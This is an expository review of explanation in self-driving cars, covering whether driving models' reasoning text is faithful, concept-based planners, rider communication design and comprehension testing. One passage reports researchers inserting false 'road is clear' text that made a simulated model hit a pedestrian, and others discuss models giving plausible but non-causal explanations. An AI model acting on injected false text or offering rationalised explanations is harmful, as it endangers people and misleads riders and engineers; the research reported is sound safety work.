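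Alpamayo 1.5 gave nearly the opposite result. Its text matched its driving less well, partly because it still produced text about slowing down when the car was already crawling. But changing the text changed the driving in the way the new text would suggest. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 m, and a text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers kept inserting a text about a car ahead, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds.

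Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test with recordings of real driving. Any rewording can shift a path slightly, so they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after paraphrasing

Suppose replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" shifts the path in the invented scene by an average of 1.2 m, while replacing it with the paraphrase "halt for the person on foot" shifts the path by an average of 0.2 m. The change in meaning then accounts for the 1 m difference.

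In Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision shifted the path by 0.64 m, while blanking out the cameras shifted it by 3.28 m, about five times as much. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had nearly five times the effect of changing its meaning.

Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues both found that the meaning of the reasoning text affects Alpamayo 1.5, and that it has less effect on Alpamayo 1, whose released version did not have the later reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. The simulator's images were unlike the real streets on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo, which probably made the model depend more on its text, so Nguyen and colleagues accept that their figures are upper limits.

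Text that affects how the car drives can also be dangerous. Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped every time for a pedestrian near the kerb. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text stating that the road was clear, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It hit a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Closer links between text and path make explanations more faithful, but they also allow a false sentence to cause a crash. ORION is less vulnerable because the meaning of its text has so little effect on its driving.

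### Removing the cited object

Changing the text tests only whether the words affect the path. To test whether the object they name affects it, researchers erase the object from the camera images and run the model again.

Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had cited as reasons, along with shadows and reflections that might have revealed them. The new texts no longer cited the missing objects, which is encouraging, but the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the text changed to a nudge left for a different vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

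Panda and colleagues erased every detected object in turn, whether or not Alpamayo 1 had mentioned it. They made about 3,000 edited images from 210 street scenes and measured how far the model's path moved each time. Some of the averages make sense. Erasing a traffic light moved the path by 0.48 m on average, compared with 0.35 m for a car, although traffic lights take up far less of the image. Results in individual scenes were stranger. In one, the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road had more influence than one stepping in front of the car.

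Alpamayo's output varies from run to run, so the researchers repeated the experiment three times with different random settings. Only 40% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three stayed there. The researchers also gave the model a single still image from the front camera and blanked out the other cameras, which is not how it normally drives and may have made the results less stable. Even so, one run with an object and one without it are not enough to show that the object mattered. An engineer needs many runs of each kind to see whether erasing the object changes the path more than chance does.

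If removing an object doesn't change what the car does, the result is also hard to interpret. Panda and colleagues point out that a person on a crosswalk and two red lights all give a car the same reason to stop, so it may still stop if one of them is removed. To separate such causes, an engineer would have to remove them together as well as one at a time.

### Training models to give their real reasons

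These tests find unfaithful explanations but don't prevent them. One way to do that is to train on better examples. The explanations in BDD-X are observers' guesses. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead proposes taking explanations from a rule-based planner's record of its decision, including the constraints that applied, the candidate paths and the safety checks. Software turns this record into text, and a neural network learns to produce both the text and the path.

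The training examples are then faithful to the planner that produced them. But the new network is a different system, and it could learn to copy the planner's reasons and paths separately. Engineers would still have to edit the network's text to find out whether it had.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes a training method that rewards consistency at every stage. An AI critic called Pinocchio checks whether the scene description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Training with this critic improved measured faithfulness by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18% over training on path errors alone.

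The paper also explains why passing these checks can't guarantee faithfulness. A model whose path depended on its reasoning would pass them all, but so could a model that worked out its path some other way and then produced a consistent explanation.

### A planner that has to use the concepts

Kenny and colleagues tried to rule out that possibility by rebuilding the last part of a planner. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, forces the planner to rank its candidate paths using scores for concepts people can understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". Nature published the work in September 2026, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint and may differ from the published ones. For example, MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives a training set of 130 million scenes, a number that is not in the preprint.

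The planner works in five steps:

1. A scene encoder turns the perception system's object list into a row of numbers, *h*.
2. A trajectory generator proposes 146 candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τ₁₄₆.
3. Another encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate.
4. A concept classifier, *C*, turns each result into a handful of concept scores.
5. A reward layer, *R′*, turns the concept scores into a single reward for each candidate, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

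The reward for candidate *i* is therefore:

*r′ᵢ* = *R′*(*C*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ)))

The original planner had no *C* and calculated the reward directly from the output of *E*, a long row of unlabeled numbers. To add the concepts, the researchers kept the encoders and the trajectory generator unchanged and trained *C* and *R′* together. *C* learned from scenes with concept labels, and *R′* learned to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. In simulation, the new planner drove about as well as the original, with differences of less than 1%.

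The claim of faithfulness is based on the formula, in which *R′* receives only the concept scores, so nothing else can affect how it ranks the candidates. The link between explanation and decision is stronger here than in Alpamayo, where the network that produces the path also has access to the image data.

### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put the system in a real car from Motional, a robotaxi company, and showed the safety driver the concept scores as percentages. According to the preprint, all the tests took place on a closed course or private lot.

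**Parked cars.** At the stop that the driver blamed on the drop-off zone, the score for "close to another vehicle" (within 3 m) was high. When the driver moved the car away from the parked cars, the score fell and the car set off. This supports the parked cars as the cause, although the move also changed the car's position relative to everything else. A bigger limitation, given in a footnote to the preprint, is that this test used another version of the system. In that version, the original planner drove as usual and the concept classifier ran alongside it. The concept scores had no effect on the driving, so the argument from the formula doesn't apply.

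At another spot, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. Shortly before each stop, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept scores. This removal test, carried out on a real road, rules out the cone as the cause. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had hallucinated a stopped vehicle.

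When the built-in safety rules stopped the car for a cyclist, the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner had not accounted for the cyclist because it had no suitable input for cyclists.

The driver was right to be cautious, but the concept score alone was weak evidence. In tests on held-out data, the cyclist score was practically useless, so a low value could have meant that the classifier had failed rather than the planner. Only the later analysis showed that the planner had failed.

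The cyclist case also shows that CW-Net can't explain every stop. CW-Net explains only how the planner ranked its candidates, so it can't explain braking triggered by another part of the software, which in this case was a backup system. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but then describes this stop, which is an exception.

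### Whether the concepts mean what their labels say

Even when the planner is in control, a concept score can determine the car's path without measuring the concept it is named after. The preprint reports an average recall of 77%, the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and an average precision of 23%, the share of its detections that are correct.

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
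| Driving slowly | 73% | 93% |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% |
| Close to pedestrian | 3% | 84% |

If the display flagged "close to pedestrian" 100 times, a pedestrian would be nearby about three of those times. Precision tends to be low for anything rare, because even a decent detector raises many false alarms when there is little to find. But riders would see the false alarms regardless of how common pedestrians were.

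This affects how to describe the stop at the traffic cone. "The car detected a stopped vehicle" suggests that the planner represented something like a vehicle. The score has 20% precision, so it may instead respond to a much wider range of situations in which human drivers tend to stop. It would be safer to tell an engineer that the score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" rose before the car braked. The engineer could then set that score to zero and rank the candidates again. If the car no longer stopped, the score was a cause of the stop, whatever it represents.

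Kenny and colleagues argue that weak concepts are informative. A planner that can't distinguish red lights from green ones will make mistakes at traffic lights, and its concept scores would help show why. They also expect better-trained networks to separate concepts more clearly. The argument that weak concepts are informative is a good one for engineers who know the error rates, but it doesn't help a rider who sees only the label.

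The scores can also carry information that the labels don't describe, a problem known as concept leakage. Invented numbers for the pedestrian scene show how this could happen.

| Candidate path | "Pedestrian" score | "Stopped" score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop 3 m short of the pedestrian | 0.704 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Stop 1 m short of the pedestrian | 0.698 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Carry on at 8 m/s | 0.660 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

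The same labels apply to both stopping paths, and a display would show 70% and 81% for each. The planner must still choose between them, and it can use only the tiny difference in their "pedestrian" scores. Here that difference has come to represent the gap left in front of the pedestrian, which none of the labels describes. *C* and *R′* can learn to use the scores this way because they are trained together and rewarded in part for matching the original planner's choices.

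The preprint doesn't measure leakage, but its results are consistent with it. The ranking was 94% to 95% accurate, even though most of the concepts were unreliable. That would be surprising if the scores contained only what their labels describe. Engineers could test for leakage by rounding each score to a plain yes or no and measuring how much worse the planner's choices become.

The display also shows scores only for the chosen path. Explaining why the car stopped instead of carrying on would require the scores for the other path. And if the generator never proposes a good path, no concept score can explain its absence. This happened in a fourth case, which Kenny and colleagues left out of their main results. The car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active, just as it had at the cone. Further analysis showed that the trajectory generator had failed and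 that the concept had not caused the braking.

### What the online study measured

To see whether the explanations would work for other people, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants in the United States. Participants watched videos of the three stops. Half read CW-Net's explanation for each stop, and the other half read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken belief.

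Average agreement with a wrong account of the car's behaviour was 3.37 among those who read CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the control group. The difference was large and held for each of the three stops. The explanations clearly made people less willing to accept the wrong account. The researchers did not ask what people believed instead, because they thought the explanations would give away the answer.

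Participants had also watched a video of the fourth case, which the researchers later removed from the analysis. As in the other cases, people who read the explanation agreed significantly less with the driver's belief, although the concept in the explanation had not caused the braking. The explanation helped the researchers find the fault in the trajectory generator, but only because they checked it against the planner, which the participants could not do.

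## Choosing how much to tell riders and when

Riders may not want to hear an explanation even if it is true. On a short city trip, a car slows, stops and changes lanes dozens of times, and hearing a reason for every action would soon become tiresome. Designers have to decide which actions to explain, what to include, how specific to be, whether to give the explanation before or after the car acts, and whether to use a voice or a screen.

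### Which events need an explanation

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people, most of them college students, to watch 38 short clips of real driving and imagine that they were passengers. After each clip, they rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was.

The average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22, so some scenes needed an explanation far more than others. But people also disagreed about the same scene, with a standard deviation that averaged 2.97, which is large on a ten-point scale. They agreed most about a clip with a sudden brake and least about one in which the car gradually sped up.

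Near-crashes had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at 0.18, compared with 0.11 for slowing down and 0.02 for scenes with pedestrians. The near-crash correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings (0.18² ≈ 0.03), too little to support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that explanations are highly necessary in near-crashes. They also suggest that people want an explanation when something unexpected happens, which fits the idea that people ask why something happened when they expected something else. Aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious ones.

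The researchers also trained a neural network on video and acceleration data to recognise moments that need an explanation. Given one moment that needed an explanation and one that didn't, it would pick the right one 68% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing, so a car that relied on it would often give explanations at the wrong time.

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, considered both what the rider was doing and what was happening on the road. They used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the front passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. Each participant tried one system that spoke immediately at every event and another that spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a fixed plan the researchers had written in advance. Participants rated each event from 1 to 7. Each pair of scores in the table gives the system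 that always spoke first, then the selective one.

| Event | Rider's activity | Selective system | Appropriate | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.17 / 5.20 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
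| Blocked drop-off | Watching a video | Waited | 4.05 / 5.00 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

The selective system interrupted people much less, with an average interruption score of 2.14 compared with 3.71. Trust was nearly the same, at 4.96 and 4.95. Waiting made messages more appropriate with no significant loss of usefulness, but silence always made the system less useful. The question itself may partly explain this result, since it is hard to rate silence as useful. The study also tested only one alternative to immediate speech for each event, so it can't show whether a delayed message about the slowdown would have been better than none.

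Riders found silence about the pedestrian no more appropriate than speech, even though they were watching the road. One participant wanted to hear about events because a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too", while another saw no need for the car to narrate what was obvious through the windscreen. Riders' trust in self-driving cars before the ride had a correlation of 0.79 with how much more appropriate they found the selective system.

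Hamid and colleagues therefore recommend separating acknowledgement from detail. In the invented scene, the car could say "Pedestrian ahead" at once and give the details only when the rider asks. This would suit the wary rider and not annoy the confident one much.

### The action, the reason or both

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared messages about what a car was doing with messages about why. Sixty-four university students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. They were in four groups, and each group got a different message just before the car braked:

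- no message
- the action: "Car is braking"
- the reason: "Obstacle ahead"
- both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Students who heard only the action strayed over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.81 times, while those who heard both the action and the reason strayed least, an average of 1.06 times. This was the only one of six driving measures on which the messages made a significant difference. But the students who heard both felt worst, and those who heard only the reason felt best. Koo and colleagues suggest that the combined message was too much to take in while driving, and that hearing only "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car.

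Riders don't steer, so the lane-keeping results don't apply to them. The preference for hearing only the reason is more relevant, because riders can already feel the car brake. But "Obstacle ahead" only describes the scene, and listeners infer that it is the reason. A designer who shortens "braking because of a pedestrian" to "pedestrian ahead" still has to check that the pedestrian caused the braking.

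The preference may also depend on the scene. Shen and colleagues asked participants to rank four message formats, which varied in whether they gave a reason and whether they used the first person ("I'll slow down") or the third. The rankings showed a significant preference in only 16 of the 38 scenes, and participants did not favor any one format overall.

The tone of an explanation also affects people's trust and mood. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, by Jin, Le and colleagues, reports an online experiment with 270 valid responses, in which people watched simulated drives with a rational explanation, an emotional one or none. Compared with no explanation, rational explanations raised trust by 0.16 points and emotional ones by 0.27. Emotional explanations also left people in a better mood than rational ones. These gains are small and came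 from clips of 15 to 25 seconds, but they suggest that a company could make riders more comfortable through tone alone. That is a reason to judge the content of an explanation separately from how it makes people feel.

### How specific to be

Omeiza and colleagues built their 2024 explainer with specific and abstract settings to test whether riders prefer vague explanations that hide the perception system's mistakes. They recruited 39 people aged 18 to 59, of whom 28 had driving licences and only two had ridden in a self-driving car. Each person wore a virtual-reality headset and took three rides through a simulated town, in varying order. A voice named other road users and gave reasons for the car's actions.

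On one ride the explanations used vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user". On the other two they were specific. The perception system had an error rate of about 5% on one of these rides, which made one of the 22 explanations wrong, and 50% on the other, which made 12 of the 24 wrong. None of the mistakes affected the driving, and the car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions throughout.

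During each ride, participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterward, they answered questions on a seven-point scale.

| Ride | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 5% errors | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 50% errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

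Omeiza and colleagues had predicted that vague explanations would make riders feel safer. They found no significant difference between the vague ride and the specific ride with few errors, and the averages are only 0.04 apart. Yet they wrote in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were minimal, and that vague ones "led to lower feelings of safety". Their statistics don't support this. In the 2025 journal version, they changed the abstract to state only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer.

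Riders felt significantly less safe when half of the specific explanations were wrong than when one was. They were also significantly more anxious on the ride with frequent errors than on either of the other rides. Their wish to take over was significantly stronger than on the vague ride, but not significantly stronger than on the specific ride with one error.

People pressed the button at almost the same rate on the ride with vague explanations (0.41 times per minute) as on the ride with specific explanations and few errors (0.38). The vague ride had more presses in total, but it was also longer, at 330 seconds compared with 256. With 50% errors, the rate was 1.07 per minute.

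In their comments, six participants described the vague explanations as unintelligible, and one wanted to hear that the light was red or green rather than hear about a "traffic sign". Ten described the specific explanations with few errors as plausible, compared with two for the vague ones. When half the explanations were wrong, 25 of the 39 participants called them implausible.

The experiment had no ride without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. It also tested no rates between 5% and 50%. The 50% rate was deliberately unrealistic, and a designer would most like to know how people react to a rate of about 10% or 15%.

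### Whether to hide harmless errors

If the perception system classifies the pedestrian in the invented scene as a cyclist but the car still stops correctly, there is some reason to hide the mistake from the rider. The car would have stopped for a cyclist too, and the rider can't take the wheel. One participant who heard "cyclist" for a pedestrian felt slightly anxious and wanted to take over, while still feeling safe in the vehicle. Revealing the mistake makes such a rider less comfortable and gives them nothing to act on.

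A broader word can also be more accurate. If all 22 explanations on a ride had class scores like those in the invented scene, and those scores were reliable probabilities, "pedestrian" would be wrong about six times on average (22 × 0.28), while "someone" would be wrong less than once (22 × 0.03).

The main argument against hiding errors is that the same mistake could matter on another street. Cyclists and pedestrians move differently, so a car that confuses them may predict their paths badly. Hearing about frequent mistakes could also help riders decide whether to get in again. Vague wording can even make a car that makes these mistakes seem more competent. After the vague ride, one participant felt that the car had "a better understanding of the surroundings" because its explanations were correct, but they were correct only because they were so vague.

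In the experiment, vague explanations gave riders no measurable benefit over specific ones when errors were rare, so there is little reason to use them in a car with good perception. Riders were much less anxious with vague explanations than with specific ones that were wrong half the time. Hiding errors therefore comforts riders most when the car is least reliable, which is also when they have the most reason to know about them.

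Saying "someone is crossing" seems acceptable when the software's classification of the person is uncertain, because the sentence is true and no more precise than the evidence. Using vague words throughout a ride to conceal a high error rate is much harder to defend. In either case, the company should keep the original classification in the car's records, where engineers and investigators can find it.

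### Before or after the car acts

People generally prefer to hear about an action in advance. University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* reports an experiment in which explanations raised trust only if they came before the car acted. Participants preferred an advance explanation to a later one, no explanation, or a request for permission. The timing made no difference to their anxiety or mental workload.

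A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, found that advance alerts did relieve anxiety. It includes two experiments with voice alerts in a simulator and two with a visual display in a real car on public roads. The two projects' findings on anxiety differ, but both favour early messages. Both studied drivers, who may need time to get ready to respond. A rider has less use for a warning, though one participant in the Omeiza experiment asked for explanations to come a few metres before the car stopped.

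How early a message can come depends on the event. A car usually has several seconds' notice of a turn or a red light, but not of the pedestrian in the invented scene. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "The car is braking because a pedestrian stepped out" takes 3.6 seconds to say, by which time the car would have almost finished its 3.75-second stop. "Pedestrian ahead" takes less than a second.

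For sudden events, the car should probably brake at once, say two or three words while braking, and offer the full reason afterwards. It should certainly not delay braking to speak first, because a one-second delay would more than double the braking it needs and make the stop more alarming.

An explanation given before the car acts can also turn out to be wrong. For example, "The car is about to change lanes because the van has stopped" becomes false if the van moves off and the planner drops the manoeuvre. Engineers could make announcements more reliable by waiting until the planner has kept the same decision for a second or so, but riders would then get less warning.

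### Voice or screen

Speech reaches a rider who is looking at a phone, but it interrupts conversation and is gone once spoken. A screen can show information all the time, and riders can ignore it, but they may also miss it.

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations on real roads, which few other researchers have done. Passengers saw the explanations through a mixed-reality display, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real surroundings. The display showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, either constantly or only when the traffic was risky.

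Showing passengers what the car perceived, without giving reasons for its actions, raised their ratings of trust, safety and usability. It also improved their awareness of the situation and didn't add mental effort. The researchers also found that a car could use an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, especially for passengers who felt overwhelmed. This is more practical than asking people which scenes need explaining, because a car can calculate risk as it drives.

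A perception display can increase riders' trust, but that trust can be misplaced. When Kenny and colleagues' car stopped for a cyclist, a screen showing the cyclist would have been correct, but it would have reassured the passenger about a planner that had failed. Riders can use such a display to check what the car has detected, but they need a separate explanation to learn what the car is doing in response.

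### Riders who cannot see the road

A sighted rider who hears "Stopping because a pedestrian is crossing" can look around to learn more, but a blind rider may not know which street the car is on, whether it has reached the destination, or what is outside the door. A description of the scene is as important to a blind rider as the reasons for the car's actions.

*Light My Way* (2025) reviews research showing that blind and visually impaired people need non-visual support throughout a trip, from finding the car to learning why it has stopped. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024) reports that blind passengers on self-driving shuttles wanted three kinds of information: the stops and departures that a bus would announce, what the sensors were detecting and how the shuttle worked, and what was happening if something went wrong.

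Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested how much audio information a self-driving car should provide. They showed 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, videos of a five-minute simulated trip with three levels of audio. The low level had only safety-related sounds. The medium level added manoeuvres and route updates, such as a detour because of a construction site. The high level also included statues along the way and a description of the drop-off area, including which side was clear for getting out.

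Trust and user experience improved with more information, but the benefit levelled off at the medium level, which visually impaired participants often preferred. They might still want the extra information on a real trip. The high level combined sightseeing details, such as statues, with a description of the drop-off area, so people who found the sightseeing tedious may have marked down both. Participants were also watching a video and didn't have to get out of the car. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) found that blind and low-vision people feel especially vulnerable when they locate, board and leave a vehicle, which is when a description of the kerb would help.

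The system also gave no spoken reason when the car stopped suddenly for pedestrians, which was one of the most important events. It only played an attention sound, so a blind passenger would have to guess the cause, while a sighted one could look for it.

A study of a robot guide dog offers some evidence on what to say in such moments. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had the robot lead 12 people along a hallway while it spoke phrases of up to eight words. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks. Participants generally gave the highest ratings to messages that came every three seconds and combined obstacles with the planned path, and lower ratings to messages that were more frequent or covered only obstacles. A similar message in a car would be "Pedestrian ahead, stopping," though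 the planned path may matter less to a seated rider, who doesn't have to follow the car's turns on foot.

Blind riders also differ in how much they want to hear. Participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* had varied views on descriptions of the surroundings, and wanted to ask for information when they needed it, partly to avoid overload. Colley and colleagues cite interviews in which blind users of services such as Uber said they like drivers to mention landmarks and obstacles at the destination, and that they ask if the driver doesn't. If a robotaxi can answer questions, it could work the same way, making short announcements about safety and arrival and letting riders ask about everything else.

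### What Waymo's assistant tells riders

Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, from July 2026, introduces a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini. Riders start it with a button on the screen and can use it to change the temperature, ask about a monument or request that the car pull over. The assistant works separately from the driving software and "does not have access to real-time driving data". If the car brakes hard and a rider asks why, the assistant has no data on which to base a faithful answer.

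In December 2025, Wong published the instructions for a prototype of the assistant, found in the code of Waymo's app, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. The prototype was never to explain, confirm, deny or comment on the car's real-time actions or on reported incidents. It was to decline and then make a general statement about safety. If a nervous rider asked "Is this safe?", the suggested reply included an assurance that the car keeps "a safe distance from everything it sees". Waymo may have changed these instructions before the release, but without driving data the released assistant still can't give the car's reasons.

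There are good reasons for this silence. A language model with no access to the planner could easily produce a fluent explanation for the braking, and the rider would have no way to tell that it was a guess. A wrong guess could frighten someone, or mislead an investigator who later heard about it. Even an assistant with access to the planner would need faithfulness checks that researchers are still developing. Keeping the assistant separate from the driving also makes clear to riders that they can't steer the car by talking to the assistant.

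But the silence leaves riders without an answer when they most want one. A passenger whose car has just driven into a construction closure would learn from the prototype only that the car puts safety first, which doesn't explain what happened. The prototype's instructions also mention CarView, a three-dimensional display of what the car perceives, so Waymo already shows riders some information from the driving software. Sighted riders can use the display to look for a cause, but blind riders can't, and they can't get that information from the assistant either.

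An assistant that has no data is right not to guess, but reassurance is a poor substitute for an answer. "I can't tell why the car stopped, but Support may be able to help" would be more honest and just as short. A better solution would be to give the assistant a few reasons recorded by the planner, like Autoware's planning factors, and let it read out only those. It could then say "The car stopped for something in its path" when the planner has recorded that reason, and otherwise say that it can't tell.

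Waymo's choices don't show what riders hear in cars run by Tesla, Zoox or Baidu. Waymo does let riders in its new vehicle, the Ojai, choose to see less, with a setting called Calm Mode that dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information. A similar setting for spoken explanations would suit the differences that Hamid and colleagues found between trusting and wary riders, as long as the quietest option still announced emergencies.

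## Testing whether people understand

Once designers decide what a car should tell its riders, they still have to test whether riders understand it or only feel informed. The table lists the main ways to measure comprehension, from weakest evidence to strongest.

| Measure | Example for the invented scene | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | "I understand why the car stopped." Do you agree? | The rider may have the wrong reason in mind |
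| Factual quiz | What did the car stop for? | The rider may only be repeating a word they heard |
| Situation-awareness probe | Who is near the car, and what will they do next? | The rider may understand the street but not the car |
| Prediction | The car approaches another parked van with nobody near it. Will it stop? | The rider may have guessed |

### Satisfaction ratings

The easiest method is to ask people what they thought of an explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, published a questionnaire for this purpose, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. It has eight statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Adapted to a car, four of the statements would be:

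- From the explanation, I understand how the car works.
- This explanation of how the car works has sufficient detail.
- This explanation shows me how accurate the car is.
- This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the car.

Even the last two measure satisfaction rather than knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which people feel that they understand, so a rider can strongly agree with all eight statements and still be wrong about the car.

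The evidence for the scale is also thin. To check that it separated good explanations from bad ones, the researchers asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but the difference was only marginally significant. The scale's eight statements are worth up to 5 points each, for a maximum of 40, so this test must have used a different version or another way of scoring. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The test therefore can't show whether people would mark down an explanation that was clear and detailed but false, which is the kind most likely to mislead a rider.

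Researchers still rely on ratings. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the eight-item scale, and *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. Ratings are an easy way to find explanations that annoy or confuse people, but they are poor evidence of comprehension.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate how well they understand the way things work. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

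1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

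People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it than they had before. They overrated this understanding more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely reasons why people think they understand something better than they do. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the whole thing works, find it hard to imagine a complete explanation, and rarely have to give one. All four could affect riders. Someone who can talk about the car's sensors, planner and brakes may feel they know how it decides to stop, and nobody is likely to ask them to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people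 may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, which could happen with robotaxis because they are easy to use.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion. Participants looked at loan applications alongside a program's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. In the online version, with 107 people, participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7 when the shading appeared.

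The participants then tried to predict the program's output in eight questions. They got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Their confidence in their understanding barely changed until they saw their results, when it fell to 3.64, lower than before they had received any explanation. In a supervised version, 40 people spent much longer on the tasks but still averaged only 2.85 right. The experiment shows that people can feel fairly well informed while getting most predictions wrong. It doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody took the test without the shading.

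Asking riders to explain the car in their own words might lower their ratings of their own understanding, but it wouldn't make those ratings accurate. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works also gave lower ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. The lower ratings may reflect general humility more than the discovery of a particular gap, so researchers still need to ask questions with right answers.

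Those questions should also cover what the explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four ways of explaining a machine-learning model. When people used the explanations they found easiest, they did well on questions about what was stated and badly on questions about what was left unspecified. A rider who hears "The car is braking because a pedestrian stepped out" may similarly assume that the car would brake for a dog, which the sentence doesn't state. A test could ask about the dog and include "can't tell from the explanation" as an answer.

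People can also understand a model better without feeling that they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites research in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's tested understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood. A mediocre self-rating is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has failed.

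### Quizzes, probes and predictions

A factual quiz has right answers and is easy to mark. But a rider who has just heard the word "pedestrian" can pick it from a list without understanding anything about the car.

Situation-awareness probes ask about a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, use a model by Mica Endsley that has three levels: perceiving the things nearby, comprehending the situation, and projecting what will happen next. In the invented scene, a researcher could pause a simulated ride as the car begins to brake and ask one question for each level:

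- Who is near the car? (A pedestrian ahead and a cyclist behind.)
- Why does the pedestrian matter? (They are in the car's path.)
- What will happen in the next few seconds? (The car will stop short of them.)

If the van hides the pedestrian, a rider who hears no explanation can only guess the answer to the first question, so the probe measures what the explanation added. But it only tests knowledge of one street at one moment, and a rider could answer all three questions correctly without knowing how the car would behave on the next street.

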